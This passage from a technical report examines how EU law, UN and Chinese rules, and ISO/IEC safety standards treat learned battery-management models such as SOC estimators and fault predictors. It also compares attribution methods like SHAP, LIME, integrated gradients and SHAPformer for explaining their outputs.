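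They take at least three cars that share the same type of monitor and read the SOCE that each one reports. Then they fully charge each car and run it through a standard laboratory driving test until the battery is empty, measuring the energy it delivers. Dividing this by the certified energy gives the measured SOCE. The error for car $i$ is

$$x_i = \mathrm{SOCE}_{\text{reported},i} - \mathrm{SOCE}_{\text{measured},i}$$

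If a car certified at 60 kWh delivers 51 kWh, it has 85 percent of its certified energy, so a monitor that reports 88 percent is off by 3 points. The monitor passes if the average error across the tested cars is below 5 points by a margin that grows with the scatter between cars. It fails if the average is clearly above 5. If the result falls in between, the testers add another car, up to a total of 16.

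Since only positive errors count against the monitor, one that reads too low will pass. But a low reading makes the manufacturer's batteries look worse, because GTR 22 then uses the monitors to judge them. Authorities collect readings from at least 500 vehicles, and 90 percent of them must meet a minimum SOCE. For passenger cars the minimum is 80 percent up to five years or 100,000 km, and 70 percent up to eight years or 160,000 km. The EU's Euro 7 regulation raises the eight-year minimum to 72 percent.

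This approach requires verified accuracy, whether the monitor uses a lookup table or a transformer. It works for SOCE because battery health changes slowly and a laboratory can measure it directly. It would be much harder to apply to RUL, because the true value is unknown until the battery reaches the end of its life. Testing 3 to 16 cars is also very unlikely to catch a monitor that is badly wrong in one car in 10,000, though it can reveal one that is usually wrong.

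UN Regulation No. 100, which covers the safety of electric powertrains, requires a limited explanation. Besides testing protections such as the overcharge cut-off, the approval authority receives a written description of the controls that manage the battery and a logic diagram of the conditions that trigger a warning. The diagram can fully describe a fixed threshold, such as a warning when a cell exceeds 60 °C. For a learned fault detector, it might show only that the warning appears when the network's score exceeds 0.8, without showing what raises the score.

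China has made its safety rules less dependent on prediction. The 2020 version of its standard for car batteries, GB 38031, required a warning at least five minutes before thermal runaway in one cell led to a fire or explosion that endangered the occupants. The 2025 version still requires a warning, but it also requires that thermal runaway in one cell cause no fire or explosion during the test.

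### When is a battery model high-risk under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies to systems that infer from data how to produce their outputs. This includes a learned estimator but not plain coulomb counting, which follows a rule that engineers write by hand. The Act's duties on interpretable output and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I.

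For a battery model, both routes depend on whether it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, this is a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, determines the intended purpose. A system used only for convenience or to optimize performance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety, so a supplier cannot avoid the rules simply by describing an SOC estimator as a range display. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case, nevertheless describes the change as narrowing the high-risk category.

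Under Annex I, a safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product covered by one of the listed EU product laws and that product must be assessed by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) treat these as separate conditions. The Batteries Regulation is not on the list, so being part of a battery does not make a model high-risk. A battery with a wireless link is also covered by the radio equipment law, which is on the list, but the 2026 amendment excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference.

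Annex III lists uses of AI rather than products, including use as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The Commission's draft guidelines interpret this category narrowly. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says a system must meet every one of several conditions to fall within it, and William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high risk AI systems* says the Commission resisted pressure for a broader reading of the high-risk class.

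#### An SOC estimator in a car

If an LSTM estimates SOC in an electric car and the BMS uses that estimate to set the charging current, the LSTM is probably a safety component, because an estimate that is too low can cause lithium plating even when the cell stays within its separate voltage limit.

The answer makes little practical difference, because vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to products in that section, and they do not include the transparency and oversight duties in Articles 13 and 14. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. Article 109 of the *EU AI Act* adds this duty to the regulation on general vehicle safety, and Article 107 adds it to the one on type approval, the process by which authorities clear a vehicle model for sale. Both articles have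 applied since 27 July 2026. For now, a car manufacturer's detailed obligations for a battery model come mainly from engineering standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

#### A fault predictor in a grid battery

A fault predictor in a large grid battery falls under Annex III if it is a safety component, which depends mostly on what happens after an alarm. A predictor that only sends the maintenance team a weekly list of weak racks would very likely not be high-risk. The European Commission gives two similar examples that are not high-risk. One is a system that warns a grid control center of a likely outage, where the warning is one precaution among several and the operator decides what to do. The other is predictive maintenance of gas pipelines, where the existing safety systems continue to work independently.

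If the same model disconnected a rack and started the fire-suppression system, it would be closer to another of the Commission's examples, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center. That system counts as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. The battery model's provider would have to meet the high-risk duties from December 2027, even if the model's weights and accuracy were the same as the maintenance version's.

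A predictor whose alarm helps an operator decide whether to shut down is harder to classify. One of the draft's examples is a system that detects anomalies to support decisions on critical functions such as shutdown procedures. Several other monitoring examples are described as having no direct safety function, but this one is not. Having a human in the loop therefore may not keep a similar product out of the high-risk class. The European Commission also notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

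A system listed in Annex III can be exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares information for someone else's assessment. The provider must still document why the system is exempt and register it.

A provider that sells the first unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it makes a significant change to the design. A fault predictor launched in November 2027 could stay on the market unchanged, while one launched in January 2028 would have to comply at once. If retraining counts as a significant change, developers have a reason not to improve old models.

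### What Articles 13 and 14 require

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for its deployers to understand what its results mean and act on them properly. A deployer is an organization or person that uses the system professionally, such as the company running a grid battery. The article does not require anyone to explain an alarm to an insurer or a later buyer of the battery.

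The provider must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. For a fault predictor, the instructions might give its false-alarm rate, the cell types in its test data and the temperatures at which it has been shown to work. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable".

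Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

Article 14 scales human oversight to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. No one could approve an emergency shutdown in the fraction of a second available, so an engineer might instead review past alarms and be able to disable the learned model while conventional protection keeps running.

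Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The article expressly excludes critical infrastructure, the category that covers electricity supply. A household that loses power because a model shut down a grid battery therefore has no right to an explanation under that article.

### Can attributions make a model "sufficiently transparent"?

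Article 14 gives some support to providers who want to use attributions, because it mentions interpretation tools as an aid to understanding outputs, and SHAP is one such tool. If an alarm comes with scores attributing it mostly to a temperature difference between cells, the operator might send a cooling technician first.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc explanations cannot meet the law's aims when the provider and recipient of the explanation have opposing interests. The scores depend on choices such as the reference data, and there is often no agreed correct explanation to compare them with, so the provider can choose the version that suits it.

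Battery contracts can create this conflict. If a warranty covers manufacturing defects but not overheating caused by the operator, a vendor whose model flags a failing rack benefits if the prediction is attributed to temperature. The objection is weaker when a company's engineers use SHAP to debug their own model, since they gain nothing from misleading themselves.

Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) conclude in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* that the Act neither requires explainable AI methods nor bans black-box models. They read it as relying on documentation and human oversight. They analyzed the Act before its adoption, but the final text kept the requirement that users be able to interpret outputs.

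The disagreement is over whether interpreting an output means knowing why the model raised an alarm or knowing how likely the alarm is to be real. An operator who knows that a 3 percent false-positive rate can produce about 300 false alarms for every real short circuit will inspect a rack before replacing it. SHAP scores for a single alarm would not reveal that ratio.

The text fits the second meaning better, because Article 13 always requires accuracy figures but asks for explanatory information only where applicable. On that reading, attributions are optional and cannot replace error rates. A convincing but unfaithful explanation could even work against Article 14 by leading an operator to trust a false alarm.

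Official guidance may eventually settle the question, but the Commission has not finished its guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Technical standards for high-risk systems are also late, which is one reason lawmakers postponed the duties.

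## What do engineering safety standards ask of a learned battery model?

Safety standards require engineers to work out how a battery system could hurt someone and to show with evidence that the design makes this sufficiently unlikely. They give far more detail than the law on how developers should build and test a model, but little on how to explain an individual estimate. Most are voluntary, though customers and approval authorities often expect manufacturers to follow them.

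### From a hazard to a safety case

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronics and software working correctly. It covers an overcharge cut-off but not a steel battery case. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The car industry has its own version, ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization.

Work under ISO 26262 starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers consider each malfunction in a concrete situation and rate how often the situation arises (exposure, E0 to E4), how severe the injuries could be (severity, S0 to S3) and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (controllability, C0 to C3). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the most stringent. If no rating is zero, adding the three digits gives the same result as the standard's lookup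 table. A sum of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A lower sum requires only ordinary quality management.

Brewer, Nasser and colleagues (2018), in *Safety Management of Automotive Rechargeable Energy Storage Systems*, carried out such an analysis of a generic car battery for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. Their worked examples include these four:

| Malfunction and hazard | Situation | Ratings | ASIL |
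|---|---|---|---|
| Battery accepts too much charge and catches fire | Unattended charging in a home garage, people in the house | E4, S2, C3 | C |
| Battery accepts too much charge and cells vent gas | The same garage | E4, S0, C3 | None |
| Battery stays connected and someone gets a shock | Car switched off, high-voltage parts exposed | E2, S3, C3 | B |
| Battery stops delivering power | Fast, heavy traffic | E4, S2, C3 | C |

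The gas release has no ASIL because the analysts assumed that nobody was near the car. But in the Swedish study of a learned SOC estimator, gas entering the passenger compartment is the worst hazard. The ratings depend heavily on which situations the analysts consider. Brewer and colleagues rated battery fires from ordinary quality management to ASIL D across their scenarios.

Engineers then turn each hazard into a safety goal with a time limit and a safe state. For battery fires, Brewer and colleagues estimated that the BMS has 200 to 700 milliseconds after the fault to reach the safe state, with the battery disconnected and the cooling on. Nobody can read an explanation in that time, so explanations can help only before release or after an incident.

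The goals lead to detailed requirements, including that the BMS must validate its SOC estimate. Brewer and colleagues call a value "validated" if it lies in the valid range and "correct" if it is also accurate.

The last step is the safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an SOC estimator, one claim might be that an underestimate cannot cause an overcharge. The supporting argument would be that a separate voltage limit stops the charger, and the evidence would be tests in which engineers deliberately corrupt the estimate and measure how quickly charging stops. An assessor can challenge the claim, the argument or the evidence.

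### Why a trained model fits badly

ISO 26262 assumes that engineers write down what a component should do, break that description into smaller parts, and check the finished code against each part. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that a learned model breaks this assumption because its training set replaces the written description and is necessarily incomplete. If the data include no charging at −10 °C, they do not define what the model should do at that temperature. Training also only fits the model to the data and does not check it against its purpose.

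Salay and colleagues examined 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units and found that about 40 percent do not apply to learned models at all, including a rule against using the same variable name for different things. Tests at the boundaries of the input range still work because they don't depend on how the component works internally. Retraining a model, even on the same data, can produce a structurally different one, so engineers cannot simply reuse an earlier safety assessment.

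Salay and colleagues recommended conventional programming for functions that engineers can fully specify, and learned models for functions that they can't, such as recognizing pedestrians. SOC estimation falls between the two. SOC has an exact definition, but engineers have no exact rule for calculating it from noisy measurements on an aging cell, so developers turn to learned models. Engineers can still write partial specifications for both pedestrian recognition and SOC estimation. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall. For SOC, one such specification is that the estimate must fall when the battery discharges.

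### Three standards in one car

ISO published a specification for this gap in December 2024, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800. It adapts ISO 26262 to AI and leaves the vehicle-level hazard analysis to the older standard. Skoglund and colleagues describe how the two fit together. For a battery with a learned SOC estimator, the division looks like this:

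| Part of the system | Applicable standard |
|---|---|
| The charging function as a whole, with its hazards and safety goals | ISO 26262 |
| Sensors, contactors and the fixed voltage cut-off | ISO 26262 |
| Conventional code that rescales sensor readings for the network | ISO 26262 |
| The trained network and its data | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Functions with complex sensors, such as cameras or radar | ISO 21448 in addition |

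ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as low sun blinding a camera. It applies where safety depends on a vehicle correctly perceiving its surroundings. ISO gives an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize performance as an example of an AI system outside the standard's scope, and a battery estimator is much more like that unit than like a camera. An estimator can still fail without a fault, for instance in cold weather that its training data didn't cover. ISO/PAS 8800 covers such failures by extending the concepts of ISO 21448.

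This scheme only partly covers a fleet model that runs in the cloud. According to ISO, the specification covers the effects that AI outside the vehicle can have on it, but not how that AI is developed. If a cloud model sends a car a new charging limit, the carmaker must consider what would happen if the limit were wrong, but the model's developer can use the specification only as a reference.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to make its own assurance argument, the document's version of a safety case. It sets no universal error rate or test length because AI uses vary too widely. The document is provisional. ISO has marked it for revision and in October 2026 registered a project for *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, the first part of a full standard.

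Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) report in *Output Type Before Quality* that Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, but the annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance rather than requirements. They see a stronger demand in the clauses on safety analysis, which require developers to identify AI errors and their causes. In a battery, for example, a current-sensor offset might make the SOC estimate too low, which leads to too high a charging current and then to lithium plating.

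Priyadershi and colleagues argue that SHAP cannot supply this chain, because it returns a ranked list of inputs with no causal links between them. A list with "current" at the top does not show whether the sensor was wrong or the cell was really under heavy load. Their argument depends on a strict statistical definition of "cause", and they acknowledge that other definitions would favor no particular method. Their own trial also gives reason to doubt that causal models are a ready substitute. On 1,996 driving clips, a fitted causal model connected only three of seven kinds of image disturbance to the vehicle's behavior, although simple before-and-after comparisons found an effect for all seven. The study covers driving, not batteries, and the researchers work for NVIDIA and scored the methods themselves.

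### Stationary storage

Grid batteries have no equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800. Their safety functions fall under IEC 61508, which grades them by Safety Integrity Level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously, SIL 2 allows at most one dangerous hardware failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years. Software errors are not random like hardware failures, so for software the standard relies mainly on rigorous development methods. Learned models therefore raise the same difficulty here as in cars.

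Battery standards add more specific tests. IEC 62619, the safety standard for industrial lithium batteries (IEC, 2022), has a chapter on the BMS with requirements for controlling overcharge, excess current and overheating. A tester can check all of these from the outside, for example by raising the voltage and seeing whether the system reacts. The standard does not cover second-life batteries, whose new owners may well have replaced the original software.

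Sunlith Energy's *IEC 62619 Explained*, a battery vendor's guide, says the 2022 edition also introduced a formal safety analysis of the BMS, with IEC 61508 at SIL 2 as one reference. Slides from The Battery Show, an industry conference, describe a similar analysis in UL 1973, a North American standard for stationary batteries. IEC's *Electrical energy storage (EES) systems* (2025) extends the safety requirements to cover a grid battery from design to the end of service.

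None of these standards appears to require an explanation of a model's output. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) comes closest. It discusses explainability as one factor in the risk of using AI but sets no requirements. It also notes that established functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. The report's planned successor was still in draft in April 2026, when the comment period closed on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain worked examples.

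The technical report does offer a useful way to sort battery models by their role:

- Level A1 covers AI that makes automated decisions inside a safety-related system, such as a network that opens the contactors.
- Level A2 covers AI inside such a system that makes no automated decisions, such as a diagnostic function.
- Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can still affect it. An SOC estimator behind an independent voltage cut-off would probably belong here, because a bad estimate makes the cut-off act more often.
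- Level D covers AI that engineers have separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function, such as a model that only ranks racks for maintenance.

Level B is for AI used only during development.

### Stuck bits in an SOC estimator

Skoglund and colleagues applied this approach to a real network, an LSTM. Their safety cage is a conventional monitor that reads voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate to prevent thermal runaway. Engineers can develop this simple monitor to a high integrity level with established methods.

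The experiment tested how the network responds to corrupted inputs. Each input was a 64-bit number scaled to between 0 and 1. The researchers fixed one bit at 0 or 1 from the start of a discharge and compared the resulting SOC estimates with those from clean data. They tested bits 3 to 64 of each input, for 372 combinations, and left out the first two bits because changing them could crash the program.

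The effect of a stuck bit depends heavily on its position, because some bits set the scale of a number and others only its fine detail. If the scaled voltage is 0.4 and bit 11 sticks at 1, the network receives 1.6, which is far outside the range of its training data. If bit 3 sticks at 0 instead, the network receives practically zero. Faults in the last bits change almost nothing.

Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. The errors also depended on how full the battery was. A voltage fault that left bit 11 stuck at 1 had a large effect only below about 44 percent SOC, because above that point the scaled voltage was over 0.5 and the bit was already 1.

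Sticking a high bit at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs, because the scaled temperature stayed close to 1. Yet the temperature fault changed the network's estimates least. Skoglund and colleagues conclude that the network's hidden weighting of its inputs makes its behavior hard to predict from the data alone. The small effect could mean that the network is robust to the fault, or that it largely ignores temperature and could fail badly in the cold. A robustness test cannot distinguish these cases, but a test on cold cells could, and an explanation method might at least raise the suspicion that the network ignores temperature.

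The study's network was trained on only six discharge cycles of one cell type, with no charging data, and its good performance was at room temperature. The researchers measured how far the estimates moved but not in which direction, even though only an estimate that is too low leads to the worst hazard. They tested stuck bits but not a steady sensor offset, which is the fault that makes coulomb counting drift. Most importantly, they left evaluation of the monitor to future work, so the experiment shows that the network needs protection but not that the cage provides it.

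Explainability is one of seven test methods that Skoglund and colleagues list for AI systems, alongside gradient-based search for difficult inputs, statistical testing, test cases designed by experts, robustness testing, cross-validation and sampling of regions where errors are likely. Of these, they used only robustness testing in the study.

### Does a safety cage make explanation unnecessary?

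If a monitor reliably prevents every dangerous outcome, the system is safe even if nobody knows why the network was wrong. ISO 26262 supports this reasoning: engineers may assign the full ASIL to the monitor and only ordinary quality management to the network, provided the two are sufficiently independent. Salay and colleagues likewise recommended limiting a learned component to known safe behavior where the ASIL is high. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) presents a monitor of this kind as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262.

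The argument works for limits that the monitor can measure directly. If a cell must stay below 4.2 V, the monitor opens the contactors when the measured voltage exceeds that limit. An explanation of the network's SOC estimate would not improve that protection. In the Swedish design, however, the network and the monitor both use voltage, so the monitor would need its own voltage sensor to remain independent.

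Skoglund and colleagues state that, in general, the monitor must be able to step in for every way the complex component can fail; otherwise, that component keeps some of the safety responsibility. For several battery hazards, the monitor cannot cover every such failure.

Lithium plating can occur while every voltage is within its limit, and no sensor in an ordinary pack measures the potential at the graphite surface. A monitor could keep its own coulomb count from the last full charge and reject any SOC estimate outside the count's margin of error. If the current sensor may be off by 0.5 A on a 60 Ah cell, that margin is 1.7 points of SOC after two hours and 20 points after a day. This check would catch many stuck-bit faults in a car that is often fully charged. In a grid battery that goes five days without a full charge, the margin would cover the entire range from 0 to 100 percent, so the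 monitor could not reject any estimate.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2023), a technical report that applies ISO 26262 to vehicle batteries, warns that safety thresholds can shift as a battery ages, which can make the BMS's monitoring incorrect. For example, a charging limit of 60 A would fill a new 60 Ah cell in an hour, but after the cell has aged to 51 Ah, the same current is 18 percent higher relative to its capacity. The monitor could use the SOH to adjust the limit, but if a learned model estimates the SOH, the monitor depends on the kind of component it is meant to check. Engineers can avoid this by setting the limit for a worn cell from the start. For a cell at 80 percent SOH, the limit would be 48 A, so a new car would charge more slowly than it needs to. Even this limit does not account for cells that have the same capacity but tolerate fast charging differently.

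Brewer and colleagues require the BMS to reach a safe state within about 200 milliseconds of detecting an internal short circuit, but detection is the difficult part. A small short that leaks 50 mA drains a 60 Ah cell by 2 percentage points a day. On the flat part of the LFP voltage curve, that changes the voltage by about 4 mV a day, and the short produces less than 0.2 W of heat. The pack's current sensor cannot register the leak because the current never leaves the cell. A monitor would have to compare cells over many days and allow for the circuits that balance them, so it would itself be an estimator with a hidden state.

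IEC 62619 relies on physical design to protect against internal shorts. Manufacturers test whether a cell withstands a short, or whether a failure spreads through the battery system. This protection does not depend on a model, but the Boeing 787 fires showed that a test can miss the kind of short that occurs in service.

Making the monitor more sensitive isn't always safer. Opening the contactors is safe when a car is parked, but on a busy highway it cuts the power, a hazard that Brewer and colleagues rated ASIL C. They describe a tension between disconnecting the battery and keeping the car powered, and propose reduced power, warnings or a controlled stop for some faults. The danger of a false alarm therefore limits how far a cage can make up for a poor model.

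Where the monitor cannot measure the dangerous quantity, the safety case needs evidence about the model itself. This might come from tests on cells with deliberate defects, a limit on how wrong the estimate can be, or an analysis of which signals a fault detector responds to. But Auto Innovators (2024), a US carmakers' association, agreed with NHTSA that no practical test yet exists for how vehicle controls handle thermal runaway from an internal short. NHTSA had proposed that manufacturers submit technical documentation. Under that proposal, a carmaker with a learned short-circuit detector would have to describe how the detector recognizes a short, and an explanation of the model could be part of the safety evidence.

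## What do attribution methods show about a battery model?

An engineer who has to describe how a learned detector recognizes a short circuit can start by finding which inputs raised its score. Attribution methods do this for one prediction at a time. SHAP, the most widely used of them in the energy sector, divides a prediction among the inputs using a rule from game theory.

### Dividing a fault score between two signs

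Suppose a detector gives a fault score between 0 and 1 based on two signs, a drop in a cell's voltage and a rise in its temperature.

| Signs present | Fault score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Voltage drop only | 0.3 |
| Temperature rise only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Together, the voltage drop and the temperature rise increase the score by 0.8. The share due to each depends on which is added first. If the drop is added first, it contributes 0.2 and the rise then contributes 0.6. If the rise is added first, it contributes 0.1 and the drop then contributes 0.7. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all orders. This gives the drop (0.2 + 0.7)/2 = 0.45 and the rise (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35, which sum to 0.8.

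For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq V \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-1-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

$V$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and the sum covers every subset $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty one. $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ are present, so the difference at the end is what $i$ adds to them. The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The example has two inputs, so for the voltage drop, $S$ is either empty or contains only the temperature rise, and each case has a weight of one half.

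*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy together. The inputs' scores add up to the outcome, two interchangeable inputs get equal scores, an input that never changes anything gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. The last condition lets software explain a random forest one tree at a time.

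The two scores do not show that the signs work together. A second detector might give 0.55 for a voltage drop alone, 0.45 for a temperature rise alone and 0.9 for both, and its Shapley values would also be 0.45 and 0.35. If the alarm threshold is 0.5, a noisy voltage sensor alone could set off the second detector but not the first. An engineer could not see this difference by comparing the detectors' Shapley values for an alarm with both signs present.

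The sign of a score matters too. *BatteryAgent* (2025) passes SHAP scores from a battery fault classifier to a language model. It ranks the classifier's ten features by absolute SHAP score, so a feature that lowered the fault score can come first.

### What it means for an input to be absent

A trained network needs a value for every input, so SHAP software can't simply leave out the temperature. It usually replaces a missing input with values from a background dataset, as *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) describes. To compute the score for the voltage drop alone, it keeps the real voltage drop, takes temperatures from, say, 100 background records, and averages the 100 outputs. When every input is absent, all the values come from the background data, and the result is the model's average output over that data, which is 0.1 in the example.

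A SHAP value depends on the background dataset used to calculate it. If a model's fault score rises by 0.01 for every degree and a pack is at 40 °C, temperature gets a SHAP value of 0.10 against summer records that average 30 °C, and 0.25 against year-round records that average 15 °C. Both are correct, because the first compares the pack with a typical summer pack and the second with a typical pack across the year. A SHAP value published without its background dataset is therefore hard to interpret.

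Borrowed values can also create impossible records. Hertel and colleagues give the example of an outside temperature of 30 °C in winter. For a battery, the software might combine a resting voltage of 4.15 V with an SOC of 10 percent. The training data contain no such records, but the model's output for them still enters the average.

The number of subsets doubles with every input, so for models with many inputs the software samples a few orders of the inputs instead of using them all. Hertel and colleagues calculate that explaining one forecast with 2,184 inputs still takes 4,368,000 runs of the model, with ten orders, each run forward and backward, and 100 background records. The LSTM that Skoglund and colleagues tested has 900 inputs, so explaining a single SOC estimate at the same settings would take 1.8 million runs. Tree ensembles avoid these repeated runs because an algorithm called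 TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly from the structure of the trees. According to *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), this speed is part of why SHAP is so common in solar power studies.

### Three other methods on a charging curve

A network might estimate SOH from a charging curve, given as the voltage at 100 moments during a constant-current charge. An aged cell's voltage climbs faster than a new one's.

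LIME makes many altered copies of the curve, runs the network on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In that formula, a slightly higher voltage at minute 20 might lower the estimate by 0.3 points. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can give different explanations of the same estimate.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline curve $x'$, such as the one the cell had when new, and changes it step by step into the actual curve $x$. The score for point $i$ on the curve is

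$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the actual curve. The derivative measures how much the SOH estimate responds to a small change in voltage $i$, and the integral averages that response between the baseline and the actual curve. The factor in front is the difference between voltage $i$ and its baseline value. The scores add up to the difference between the SOH estimates for the two curves. Software usually approximates the integral using a limited number of points, though *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows how to calculate it exactly for some common types of network.

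A transformer that divides the curve into segments computes a set of attention weights for each segment, and each set sums to 1. A weight of 0.4 on the segment from 3.8 to 3.9 V means that this segment made up 40 percent of the mixture passed to the next step. The weight does not show whether the segment raised or lowered the SOH estimate, and it can be large even if later layers barely use the result. Hertel and colleagues call the use of attention weights as explanations controversial.

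These methods can disagree about a model that everyone understands. Suppose the fault score from the earlier example follows the formula

$$f = 0.1 + 0.2d + 0.1r + 0.5dr$$

where $d$ and $r$ measure the voltage drop and the temperature rise on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula reproduces all four scores in the table. When both signs are at full strength, and the baseline is a pack with neither, the methods give these results:

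| Method | Voltage drop | Temperature rise | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| LIME, with very small alterations | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

LIME's numbers are higher because they measure how steeply the score responds at that point, not how much of the 0.8 each sign contributed. SHAP and integrated gradients match partly by coincidence. If the last term were $0.5d^2r$, the four scores and the SHAP values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would give 0.53 and 0.27.

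### SHAPformer

The need to invent values for absent inputs produces impossible records and accounts for much of the computation. Hertel and colleagues, most of them at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, avoided this with SHAPformer, a transformer for time series published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. During training they hid parts of the input by blocking the network's attention to them, so it learned to forecast from whatever was left. They can then compute $f(S)$ by running the network with only the inputs in $S$.

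Scoring inputs in groups also reduced the number of subsets. Each of the seven preceding days forms one group, and each additional variable, such as temperature or public holidays, forms its own group. With 13 groups there are 8,192 subsets, few enough to run them all.

SHAPformer forecast hourly electricity demand for the German grid operator TransnetBW and hourly electricity prices for Germany and Luxembourg, both for a week ahead. Its error was 265.9 MW for demand and €33.00 per MWh for prices, compared with 263.1 MW and €35.79 for an ordinary transformer. Explaining a forecast took less than a second, while the standard sampling method, PermutationSHAP, took 8 minutes for demand and 13 for prices. The faster explanations required two to thirteen times as much training time.

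In one of two checks of the explanations, Hertel and colleagues generated an artificial time series from a known formula, which they used to calculate the correct SHAP values. SHAPformer's importance scores were off by an average of 1.64 percentage points, compared with 7.98 for PermutationSHAP and 5.41 for the best of the other methods. SHAPformer gave almost no importance to two inputs that were pure noise, but it underestimated the effect of the month. The comparison favors SHAPformer somewhat, because the correct values were calculated using its own assumptions about how to treat related inputs. The other SHAP methods were also applied to a different network, so some of the gap may come from a real difference between the networks.

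The real data have no correct answer to compare against, so the researchers checked the explanations for plausibility, meaning agreement with an expert's expectations, using what they knew about electricity markets. As expected, the explanations showed demand falling on weekends and wind lowering prices. Across five training runs, SHAPformer's importance scores differed by one to two percentage points, two to four times as much as those of the other SHAP methods.

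None of the three datasets came from a battery, and KIT's *Explainable AI for Energy Systems* mentions smart car charging and home storage only as long-term uses. The method cannot explain an SOC estimator that is already in a car, so applying it would mean training a new network. Its explanations would also be coarse, because the number of subsets doubles with each added group of inputs. Dividing voltage, current and temperature into four time windows each makes 12 groups and 4,096 subsets, but ten windows each would make 30 groups and more than a billion subsets. Training with hidden inputs may still benefit batteries, because Hertel and colleagues expect it to make models more robust to missing values, and battery sensors can fail.

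In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel and Nikoltchovska (2026) calculated SHAP values for day-ahead demand forecasts by withholding inputs from two large pretrained models. The models needed no special training for this because they already accept incomplete inputs. The same approach could work for large pretrained battery models if they accept incomplete inputs too.

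### Choosing inputs

Battery researchers often use attributions to decide which measurements a model needs. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *DLinear-based Prediction of Remaining Useful Life of Lithium-Ion Batteries*, started with 20 features from four cells that NASA had aged. DLinear, a simple forecaster built from linear layers, had an RMSE between 0.0055 and 0.0084. SHAP gave the highest ranks to the variance of voltage and temperature during discharge and to constant-current charging time. With less training data, however, choosing features by SHAP worked worse than choosing them by correlation. This is likely because SHAP ranks features by how much the trained model relies on them, and a model trained on little data may rely on the wrong ones.

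In *An explainable artificial intelligence-based feature engineering strategy for lightweight battery health estimation*, Wang, Lier and colleagues (2026) estimated SOH from short stretches of data with several types of model. In their SHAP analysis, voltage features mattered most during charging, and derived features, which describe how the signals change, mattered most during discharging. Combining raw, derived and smoothed features worked better than using any single group, and the best combinations also worked on an independent dataset. The researchers conclude that for this task the choice of features matters more than the complexity of the model, which is useful for a BMS with a small processor.

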